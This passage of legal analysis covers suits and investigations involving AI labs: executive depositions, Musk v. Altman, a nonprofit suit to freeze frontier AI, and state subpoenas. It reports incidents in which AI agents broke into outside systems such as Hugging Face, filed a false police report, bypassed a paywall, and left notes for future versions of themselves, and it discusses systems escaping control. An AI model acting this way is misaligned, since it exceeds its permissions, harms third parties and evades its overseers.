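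An executive can be involved in a civil case as a defendant, as the company's representative, or as an outside witness, and this role affects how easily lawyers can compel the executive to testify.

A plaintiff can normally depose a defendant by sending notice, without a subpoena. But the apex rule can still protect a chief executive who is named as a defendant, as it did Countryman. Frysinger had accused "all defendants" in general terms of what the company's staff had done. An executive accused of breaking his own promises is in a different situation, because his subordinates cannot testify to what he meant when he made them.

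When lawyers depose a company itself, the company picks someone to answer on a list of topics. That person need not have seen the events, but the company has to prepare them to give its answers. In the OpenAI copyright suits, Magistrate Judge Wang found in March 2026 that the company's representative, Vinnie Monaco, "was not sufficiently or properly prepared", according to the finding published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI litigation. Wang also found that the pattern of objections, and the answers Monaco gave as a result, had obstructed a fair examination. Under the apex rule, this kind of deposition is one of the main substitutes for questioning the chief executive. A company that sends an unprepared representative therefore weakens its argument for protecting its chief executive, although Wang's finding did not concern that question.

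Lawyers need a subpoena to require testimony from an outside witness, meaning anyone who is not a party and does not speak for one. Two AI executives have resisted such subpoenas in suits against OpenAI.

In January 2025 a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI for 18 months asked a federal judge in San Francisco to quash a subpoena from writers who were suing OpenAI over the use of their books. According to the Daily Journal's *Lawyers oppose Anthropic leader's subpoena in OPENAI case* (2025), his lawyers called the subpoena "unduly burdensome" and argued that he had no unique knowledge of OpenAI's practices. Executives make the same argument under the apex rule, but he was not a top executive at OpenAI, and the writers presumably wanted to know what he had seen as an employee. His current job makes a deposition more inconvenient, but he is no less useful as a witness. It is unclear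 how the judge ruled.

The other witness was Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who ran the company for a few days in November 2023 after its board dismissed Altman. Musk wanted to depose her. His process servers and investigators tried to hand her a subpoena 11 times, and he complained that she and her security staff had "stonewalled" them. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that a federal magistrate judge let him send it by FedEx instead in October 2025, less than a month before an investigator climbed onto a theatre stage to serve Altman. Musk could pay for 11 attempts and the judge in his case allowed delivery by courier, but a subpoena sent that way would not have bound Altman without his cooperation.

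### Brockman's journal

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, kept a personal journal that came to light in Musk's suit. In the same March 2026 order, Wang told OpenAI to give it to the plaintiffs in the copyright suits as well. The apex rule would not have protected the journal, because the rule limits depositions. A private journal can also reveal more than a deposition, because its author writes without facing hostile questions or having a lawyer present.

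Plaintiffs in one suit can obtain evidence found in another. Copyright plaintiffs who did not know about the journal got it because Musk's lawyers had already found it. Campaigners who later sued a lab might benefit in the same way if they persuaded a judge that the material was relevant to their claims.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, which grew into a company valued at $852 billion. In 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, and later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. He accused them of turning a charity into a business for their own gain.

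Musk was a competitor rather than an activist. He had founded another AI lab, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI called the case an attempt to damage a rival. Days before the trial he dropped his fraud claims, leaving two main claims. One was breach of charitable trust, the claim that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose. The other was unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had profited at his expense in a way the law should not allow.

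In KQED's *How to Unscramble an Omelet in Silicon Valley* (2026), Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, asked why a competitor could bring such a case. State attorneys general normally protect charitable assets. California's attorney general had already negotiated an agreement with OpenAI in 2025, and Delaware's had declined to object to the company's new structure. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let OpenAI's witnesses tell the jury that they had negotiated with both offices but not how the negotiations had ended, because nobody from either office would be available for cross-examination. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told KQED that the trial was "sort of the fallback option" when there was little federal regulation of the labs.

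Musk's demands would have changed OpenAI more than anything Stop AI has done. He asked the court to make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, unwind the for-profit company, and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026). None of this would have banned superintelligence, so a reorganised OpenAI could have gone on building it, as could xAI.

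Gonzalez Rogers made no special arrangements for famous witnesses. In March, she reminded both sides in *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) to secure their live witnesses by notice, subpoena or written confirmation. At the hearing that preceded the order, she told the lawyers that everyone "will come in through the front door of the courthouse", Local News Matters reported.

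The trial opened on 27 April 2026, and Musk testified for three days. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the jury on 11 May that Musk had never complained to him about Microsoft's investments. Altman took the stand the next day. He said the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, and that Musk "did try to kill" OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, focused on Altman's honesty. Asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." Asked whether business associates had called him a liar, he said he had heard people say so.

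Stop AI had hoped Altman would instead be cross-examined about whether he was knowingly endangering humanity. Molo had little room to ask about this because the judge had already excluded most of that subject from the trial.

### The limits on Russell's testimony

Musk's only expert on AI itself was Stuart Russell, who also testified for Wynd Kaufmyn. Before the trial OpenAI filed a motion to exclude him. His report offered four opinions:

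1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without more work on understanding and controlling it, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider harm to society.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks.
4. If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

At the hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer focused on extinction risk. He said that Russell put it at 1 to 3% a year over ten years, with no scientific basis for the figure. That compounds to between just under 10% and about 26% over the decade, which is close to the range campaigners usually quote. The lawyer also argued that such testimony might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Musk's side replied that Russell was only citing industry leaders' estimates to show that a risk existed.

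Partly because of that reply, Gonzalez Rogers excluded the fourth opinion and admitted the first three in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued on 25 March. She did not doubt Russell's qualifications, and she rejected OpenAI's argument that his views were irrelevant because he had not studied its safety practices. But Musk had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own, and an expert may not simply pass on what other people have said outside court. She also held that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value.

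Molo tried again on 30 April, before the jury came in. "We all could die because of AI," he told the judge, according to NTD. She replied that it was ironic for Musk to raise the danger while running a company in the same field, and that plenty of people would not want to leave humanity's future to him either. She acknowledged that there were risks but said this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". She said that perhaps "one day in a federal court in this country we have that trial".

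Her ruling on the numbers seems right. An expert who won't defend a figure shouldn't put it before a jury, since nobody could usefully cross-examine him on it. Excluding the whole fourth opinion is harder to justify from the order alone, because the opinion as worded contains no probability. Russell could have said that unaddressed risks might become catastrophic without quoting anyone's estimate. Her comments in April give a better reason, which is that the jury had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments to Musk, and the answer would be the same whether uncontrolled AI might kill thousands of people or everyone.

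Musk's side could fairly answer that the danger was relevant to the case, because fear of AI was his stated reason for founding OpenAI. Musk testified that AI could solve all diseases and make everyone wealthy "but it could also kill everyone". The jurors heard the extinction claim from a businessman describing his motives, but the leading expert who took the same danger seriously could not repeat it.

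In early May, Russell told the jury about the risks of AI, including cybersecurity risks, and about the competition to build AGI. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* judged that his testimony gave jurors a serious framework but did not show that OpenAI had breached any particular commitment. He could not have shown that, since he offered no opinion on what OpenAI had done.

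The order is one trial judge's decision in one case, and it does not prevent experts from discussing extinction in others. Kaufmyn's defence made the danger relevant in a way that Musk's claims did not. Any expert who relied on a survey or on Hinton's percentages would still face the hearsay problem. An expert could avoid it by defending their own estimate, but would then have to explain how they reached it, and nobody has a well-tested method for that.

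### The verdict on timing

A nine-person jury took less than two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*).

Most civil claims have a time limit, so that people do not have to answer for old events after memories fade. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He filed his federal suit in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives a cut-off of November 2021 for a third claim.

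Musk testified that he had realised in phases what was happening and had grasped its full extent only around 2022 or 2023. OpenAI's lawyers argued that someone so close to its early planning must have known much sooner. The Ringer (2026) described his account as hard to reconcile with old tweets, emails and term sheets, which suggested that he had held the same grievance years before the cut-offs. It also cited a count of 150 to 200 occasions during the trial when a witness could not remember something, nearly all on Musk's side.

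Musk called the result "a calendar technicality". He has a point, because the verdict form contained answers only about time limits (The Decoder, 2026), and no jury has decided whether Altman and Brockman broke their promises. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. That claim goes beyond the verdict, since the jurors may well have agreed with him but were not asked about it. The judge said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding on time limits, so Musk will probably need to show a legal error to overturn it.

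Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and Bloomberg Law described the dispute as heading there with its core claims untested. A later IBTimes Australia article about an appeal concerns a separate suit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. A lower court has dismissed that suit twice. No ruling on Musk's own appeal has been reported.

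### Why Altman testified in Oakland

The simplest difference from the protesters' case is that Musk accused Altman personally. The jury had to consider what Altman had promised and intended and whether he had profited. He knew more about those things than anyone else, so even a judge who applied the apex rule generously would have found it hard to excuse him from testifying. In the protesters' case in San Francisco, he was an outside witness and apparently hadn't seen the trespass.

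He also had a reason to appear. Ruwitch describes Molo as cross-examining him, which suggests that OpenAI's own lawyers had called him. If a defendant accused of stealing a charity stays away, the jury is left with his opponent's account. By contrast, OpenAI had nothing to gain from his appearance at the trial of people who wanted to shut it down. An activist who wants a chief executive on the stand is therefore more likely to succeed by suing him over something he did than by being prosecuted for blocking his door, though she would need a legal claim of her own.

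The apex rule probably decided neither case. It applies to civil discovery, and Kaufmyn was a criminal defendant whose subpoena asked Altman to appear at trial. Her lawyers had to show that his testimony would be material and helpful. The two tests are similar, though, in that a judge wants to know why this particular person is needed, and fame or general responsibility for a company is a weak reason.

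Discovery also gave Musk's lawyers a practical advantage over Kaufmyn's, who could only guess how a witness would answer. Musk's lawyers went into court with private messages, journal entries and recorded depositions, so they could choose their questions knowing much of what the answers should be.

### What the civil suits made public

The most quoted lines came from Brockman's journal. He wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the nonprofit" from Musk and called doing so "pretty morally bankrupt". Elsewhere he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He disclosed at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, which reported the ruling that sent the case to a jury, quoted another line from the evidence: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit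 company with a declared public purpose, which is roughly what OpenAI became.

These passages are embarrassing, but they show less than Musk's lawyers claimed, since a person who writes that something would be wrong may be talking himself out of it. The passages are good evidence that at least one founder saw early on that the mission conflicted with making money. They are weaker evidence that anyone planned a fraud, a claim Musk dropped before the trial.

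Testimony from Altman's colleagues was more damaging to him. Murati testified by video that he had created distrust among senior staff and deceived them, and that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" during the 2023 crisis, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. She also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. Several witnesses, including former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about his truthfulness.

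The judge excluded a former OpenAI executive's May 2024 posts about why he had left, because they were hearsay and Musk had no other relevant use for them. She excluded quotations from a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's dismissal for the same reason, but let Musk use testimony about an *Economist* article because Toner and McCauley, who wrote it, had answered questions about it under oath. Campaigners rely heavily on resignation posts and press reports, but such material is of little use in court unless the author testifies.

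Almost all of the new evidence concerned money, control and honesty. Very little concerned what OpenAI's models could do or what its engineers feared, because nobody's claim depended on that. The testimony about Altman came from people who had worked beside him and is directly relevant to anyone deciding whether to trust a lab's promises about safety, but it doesn't help settle whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

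Musk was also cross-examined, and said that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own. The judge let OpenAI ask about his rival company, his relationship with a former OpenAI director and his trip to the Burning Man festival during the 2017 negotiations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) concluded that neither side had come out unscathed. A billionaire can withstand that kind of exposure more easily than a small campaign group can. OpenAI also used the Musk litigation to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised it.

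## Lawsuits and official investigations aimed at frontier AI development

Elon Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI's founders had been honest, and a win would not have stopped anyone from building superintelligence. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to forbid five AI developers from making their systems any more capable. Several state attorneys general had already begun to sue or investigate OpenAI, which the law makes easier in some ways for them than for a charity.

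### Suing for an order instead of money

Most people who sue an AI company want compensation. Matthew Platkin, the former attorney general of New Jersey who filed the nonprofits' case, had brought such a suit in March. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) describes his client as a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman who blames long exchanges with ChatGPT for severe psychiatric harm. To win damages, she has to prove the harm and show that the product caused it, and the court then decides the amount. The same suit also seeks an order requiring stronger protections, according to Explore New Jersey's *Former New Jersey Attorney General Matt Platkin Takes OpenAI to Court*.

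People who fear that AI will cause extinction need an injunction, because a rich company can pay damages and carry on. An injunction governs future conduct, so the plaintiff need not wait for a disaster, and a company that disobeys it is in contempt of court. The main attraction of such a suit is that a group that has failed to get a law passed can ask one judge for much the same result, which is also the main reason a judge might refuse.

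The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, and a judge decides those claims without a jury. A final order comes only after a trial, which may be years away. In the meantime, plaintiffs may ask for a preliminary injunction, and the judge considers how likely they are to win and which side would suffer more before trial. If the judge grants it, the plaintiffs normally have to post a bond to cover the defendants' losses in case the order was a mistake. Five large AI developers could plausibly put the cost of a pause at billions of dollars, which no charity could guarantee. California exempts public bodies from the bond requirement.

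An earlier plaintiff asked for much less than a freeze on development. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* is a first-person account of a federal suit over risks to Hawaii. The suit sought safeguards against the manipulation of democratic processes and measures to protect the islands' culture and natural resources. The plaintiff argued that these demands only held OpenAI to safety standards it had publicly endorsed. A judge could imagine enforcing an order granting these demands.

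### The San Francisco complaint

The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, part of the movement behind the October walkout. The four groups that campaign mainly over extinction are not parties. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX companies that hold Musk's AI business.

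Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

1. recursive self-improvement of AI systems;
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

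The list includes break-ins by AI agents to outside computers. These have happened, and nobody disputes that they harm the owners. The list also includes building a superintelligence, but nobody has yet announced one, and no California statute mentions building one as an offence.

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the court order the plaintiffs want, which would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day of filing. The order would also stop the companies from letting AI systems run or direct research into more capable AI. Existing products could stay on sale.

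Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The plaintiffs add four more incidents. According to news reports cited in the complaint, OpenAI's systems tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database, while Anthropic's sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and went around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. These incidents help the plaintiffs because they don't depend on predictions of future harm. They are much less useful against Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose systems caused none of the five.

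### Executives' warnings as evidence

The plaintiffs' most distinctive tactic is to use the defendants' own statements as evidence of the danger. Kaufmyn's defence had wanted to do something similar, but she could use Altman's warnings only to explain her own fear. A party to a civil case has more freedom because the hearsay rule generally doesn't exclude an opponent's own statements. That party can therefore use what a chief executive says on the company's behalf against the company, as evidence that the statement is true.

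Some of the complaint's quotations are much stronger than others. It quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that "great companies" would appear in the meantime, which sounds at least half like a joke. The other 2015 quotation calls superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman wrote it that February, months before OpenAI was founded, so OpenAI's lawyers can say that he was not speaking for the company. The plaintiffs also splice together parts of a 2016 *New Yorker* interview to show Altman preparing to survive an attack by AI, but in that interview he also listed a synthetic virus and nuclear war among his fears.

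Amodei gave a more recent and more specific estimate in 2025, putting the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, also gives his 75% chance that it goes well. "Really, really badly" is not the same as extinction, though the plaintiffs write in their introduction that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to devastation up to and including everyone's death. They connect the 25% to biological attacks by citing a warning Amodei gave the Senate two years earlier.

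The best evidence comes from formal documents. Two days before the plaintiffs filed, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from shareholders who later claim that nobody warned them, but a company that has told investors a risk may be uninsurable would have difficulty arguing in court that it is fanciful. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's description of the July incident as a "warning shot". That statement is harder to dismiss as speculation because it concerns something that had already happened.

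The plaintiffs quote Google DeepMind researchers, who thought AGI plausible by 2030 and named harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also quote Musk, who compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has acknowledged concerns about misuse and about keeping control of superintelligence, but in August he also argued that AI would bring people more prosperity, health and freedom, as earlier advances had. The plaintiffs therefore have the least evidence against Meta, although the order would bind it equally.

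Warnings from departing staff will be harder to use. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* reports that the plaintiffs rely on David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, who called the risks "much larger" than a meltdown at a single nuclear power station. He had already left the company, so his words are not OpenAI's. The judge in Musk's case excluded a former executive's posts about his resignation as hearsay, so Robinson would probably have to testify.

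In *Park v. Board of Trustees* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a defendant cannot use the state's special procedure for dismissing lawsuits that attack free speech merely because speech is evidence of some other wrong. That holding answers a complaint companies might make, that the suit punishes them for speaking candidly. There is more reason to worry that if warnings about catastrophe are used as admissions in court, lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them, and the public will learn less about what the labs fear.

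### What the plaintiffs have to prove

An admission of danger isn't enough to win. To get the order, the plaintiffs must establish that:

1. the companies' conduct has cost them money or property;
2. the conduct is unlawful or unfair under California law;
3. harm will probably follow or continue unless the court acts;
4. the court can write and supervise a workable order, and neither federal law nor the right to free speech forbids it.

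### Standing and the cost of responding to AI

Standing, the right to bring a suit, usually requires the plaintiff to have been harmed. Until 2004 anyone could sue on the public's behalf under California's Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. Some lawyers used this to pressure small businesses into settlements, and voters responded by passing Proposition 64. A private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition".

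The four groups argue that the threat from each company's models forced them to divert resources from other planned work, a claim EconoTimes reports for Irreplaceable in particular. None of the groups claims that an AI agent hacked it.

The California Supreme Court accepted a claim of this kind in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The health insurer Aetna had adopted a policy that the doctors' association thought would penalise its members for referring patients outside the insurer's network. The association's staff spent at least 200 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors about it. The court held that staff time has value, and that an organisation can lose money or property by using that time to counter a threat to its mission. Time spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it does not count as such a loss.

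This precedent probably allows at least one of the groups to sue. Public Citizen also works on drug prices, trade and election spending, so it can plausibly show that its work on rogue AI agents took time from those issues. The Alliance for Secure AI has a harder task, because it works only on AI and the companies can ask what it would have been doing otherwise. They can also ask for timesheets showing which work responded to Meta's conduct and which to OpenAI's. One suitable plaintiff should be enough for the case to proceed, but each defendant can demand proof that its own practices caused the loss.

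The choice of a state court matters because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot gain standing in federal court just by spending money to campaign against what a defendant does. The defendants would find it difficult to move the case to federal court because the nonprofits rely on state law and have sued companies mostly based in California. Even if they succeeded, a federal judge who found no standing would ordinarily send the case back to state court instead of ending it.

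### Finding a broken law or an unfair practice

The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To show that a practice is unlawful, a plaintiff must identify another law that it breaks. A practice may be unfair without breaking another law, but judges disagree about what the plaintiff must show instead. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require that it offend a policy the legislature has already declared. Athrappully reports that the complaint cites three such policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, keeping businesses from creating public nuisances, and protecting computers from unauthorised access.

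The computer access claim is the most concrete, since AI agents did get into other people's systems. But California's computer crime statute punishes people who *knowingly* gain access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The plaintiffs respond by citing a newer California law that bars a company that develops AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused a plaintiff's harm autonomously. That rules out one defense, but it doesn't obviously show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The law also refers to harm to a plaintiff, which would help Hugging Face much more than Public Citizen. The claim is also poorly suited to limiting AI capabilities, because a judge persuaded by the hacking could order companies to keep agents off the internet during testing without restricting how capable the next model is.

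**Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is conduct that endangers the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. Platkin argued in the groups' announcement (published in full in the Orlando Advocate as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*) that the labs create one whenever they knowingly build and release systems that could cause a catastrophe. Judges can stop a nuisance before anyone gets hurt, but they generally want proof that the harm is probable, not just possible. A 25% chance with no date given is a very serious risk, but it falls short of "probable". California also lets private plaintiffs sue over a public nuisance only if it causes them a special injury, and the groups presumably hope that the Unfair Competition Law will let them avoid that restriction.

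California's main statute on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The attorney general enforces it. Plaintiffs can argue that a company which admits it can't control its models offends the state's policy that development be safe. The companies can reply that the legislature set rules for frontier models on the assumption that companies would keep building them. The companies have the better reading of the policy. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill that still would not have frozen development, so a judge who ordered a freeze would be going well beyond a measure that California had already rejected.

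The plaintiffs would do better with a judge who weighs harm against usefulness, since few benefits compare with the survival of everyone alive. The judge would then have to decide how likely the harm is and whether the companies can manage it. The commentator Pascal Hetzscholdt, who analysed the 63-page complaint the day after it was filed, objects in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026) that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. Aircraft and medicines also behave in ways that nobody can predict completely, and regulators allow them because people can test and monitor the risks. This is a fair criticism of the black-box argument, but it is less convincing about the July incident, in which the controls failed and OpenAI took days to find out.

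### Whether a judge could run a freeze

California courts can decline to issue an injunction under this law if it would require the judge to act as a regulator. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeal court refused to reopen a health insurer's arrangement for sharing financial risk with a medical group, because doing so would have drawn judges into complex economic policy better left to legislators and agencies. The companies will surely cite such decisions. They can also argue that Congress may soon act, since the Associated Press reported that the Democrats had won control of it that month after promising to regulate AI.

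The words "more capable" would immediately cause disputes. If a lab retrained its best model to refuse to help with biological weapons, and the new version was also slightly better at coding, the order read literally would forbid the safer model. If a lab's best system on the day of filing was unreleased, the lab could start selling a product stronger than its existing ones without breaching the order. Judges would need expert help to settle such disputes, and each side's experts would favour different tests.

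A freeze is nevertheless easier to supervise than some gentler orders. Large training runs use enormous numbers of chips for weeks or months, and a court can check whether one is happening without deciding what counts as safe, as it would have to if the order let training continue "safely". The part of the order on AI-run research would be harder to enforce, because engineers at these companies already use AI constantly and it is hard to distinguish an assistant from a system that directs the research.

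The order would bind only the defendants. Other developers, including those in China, could continue, so even complete success would reduce the risk of extinction only to the extent that nobody else caught up. The plaintiffs can fairly reply that a court rules on the parties before it, and that it would be strange to let five companies endanger people because a sixth might. A lab that solved the control problem could also ask the judge to lift the injunction, since judges can do so when circumstances change.

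### Federal law and free speech

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, a rule called preemption. There is currently little federal law to conflict with, as the Associated Press noted that Congress had stopped short of regulating the technology. On 29 September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on superintelligence that, according to EconoTimes, asks for outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timeline or sanction. A voluntary agreement does not ordinarily displace state law. The companies could argue instead that one San Francisco judge shouldn't set national policy on a technology in which the President wants to outpace China. That is a reasonable policy point, but it would be a much stronger legal argument if Congress had legislated. A new federal statute could immediately end the case or strengthen it, depending on what it left to the states.

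The First Amendment may be a bigger obstacle to the order's limits on releasing models than to its limits on training them. American appeals courts have treated computer source code as protected speech, and a ban on releasing a model that produces text resembles a ban on publishing. Training a model looks more like manufacturing, and the plaintiffs object to what the systems can do, not to any opinion they express. But part of what makes a language model dangerous is the information it can give people, such as instructions for making a weapon, so the companies could still argue that the order restricts speech. A judge who took that argument seriously could still restrict training and AI-run research without restricting releases.

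### Reactions and current status

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Bot Mutiny found no ruling or filed response as of 13 November. Defendants in California have 30 days to answer after being served, so the first answers were due about 12 December at the earliest.

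Outside lawyers had doubts about such a case before anyone filed this one. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, from September 2026, examined whether anyone could sue before disaster struck, and its full headline continued "Not So Fast, Attys Say". Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have shown that the safety problems are real but considers the injunction "considerably more difficult". His view seems right. The plaintiffs have a decent chance of establishing standing and some chance of proving that one or two companies broke a law, but a poor chance of getting a judge to stop five companies from improving their products.

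Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued for the opposite reason, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. An injunction against further development might help the companies with the antitrust claim, because a firm that stops on a judge's orders is not conspiring with its rivals.

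### Suits by state governments

Florida has come closer than any campaign group to the result the nonprofits want. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September the state asked for an order that would let OpenAI develop new models only under outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. After the September filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place.

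The pause is a striking concession that no judge had ordered, but its cause is unclear. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop after its agents broke into other organisations' systems, and a company facing a hearing also has an incentive to show that no order is needed. The lawsuit may have affected the timing or the announcement more than the decision.

Florida also sued Altman himself. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment. If the state can support that allegation, it has an answer to the usual objection under the apex rule. The San Francisco plaintiffs sued only companies, so Altman would be a company witness in that case.

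Eight more states sued OpenAI in October in courts around the country, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. In practice, that condition might amount to a freeze, because nobody has an accepted method of proving that a self-improving system meets it.

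A state can sue without showing that it lost money. The California Attorney General and six district attorneys used this authority under the Unfair Competition Law to sue a magazine subscription business. If the attorney general brought the nonprofits' claim, standing would no longer be in dispute and the state wouldn't have to post a bond, but it would still have to identify a law the labs had broken.

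### Subpoenas without a lawsuit

An attorney general can also demand evidence before deciding whether to sue. The defendants in the Stop AI case needed a pending prosecution to summon Altman, and Musk's lawyers needed a civil suit, but an investigative subpoena requires only a law that authorises the investigation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a federal agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that the law is not being violated. State rules vary, but the recipient can usually ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand that is irrelevant or too burdensome.

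Alabama used this power in August 2026. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* orders OpenAI to produce documents and written answers about the July incident. (*Duces tecum* is the Latin label for a subpoena that demands documents.) Its 16 requests cover the following, among other things:

- the name of every employee, officer and agent involved in the incident or in the testing that led to it;
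- every network, account and computer that the agents used, and the losses that anyone suffered;
- how OpenAI discovered the incident, and which safety measures it had in place;
- everything about the unreleased model involved;
- any other case in which its agents entered systems without authorisation;
- any notes that its models left "apparently for future versions of itself", a phrase taken from a Reuters report.

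The state is investigating a failed security test under a law against deceiving consumers, presumably to find out whether OpenAI's public claims about safety matched what its staff knew. Several of its requests fit that theory, including one for records of concerns about missing safety procedures.

The state also asks OpenAI to identify everyone who has complained about the safety or security of its model testing. Those people would be the state's best witnesses, though some may have expected their complaints to stay inside the company.

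The subpoena is addressed to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, as the person who receives legal papers for the company. None of its 16 requests names Altman or asks for an executive's testimony. But its definition of OpenAI includes officers and board members, so it would cover Altman's messages about the incident. Alabama's lawyers can get those messages without the fight over his time and importance that a deposition would bring.

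There is no sign that campaigners asked for the subpoena. The state's lawyers cite OpenAI's blog post, Hugging Face's technical report and Reuters, and mention no advocacy group. Campaigners would not automatically see what OpenAI hands over, since investigators often keep such material confidential unless they sue.

California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September after a series of incidents involving its models, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It is unclear which documents the state demanded or whether it named any executives. The subpoena matters more than Alabama's in one respect, because California is OpenAI's home state and its attorney general could bring the same kind of claim as the nonprofits without their difficulty over standing. According to Bot Mutiny, the Federal Trade Commission sent similar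 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and the European Union's AI Office asked both companies for information.

Campaigners had previously asked California to investigate OpenAI on other grounds. In *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, Public Citizen urged Attorney General Rob Bonta for a second time to examine whether the company still deserved its nonprofit status. That request concerned money and corporate purpose, and it came well before any of OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers.

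## Company subpoenas served on critics

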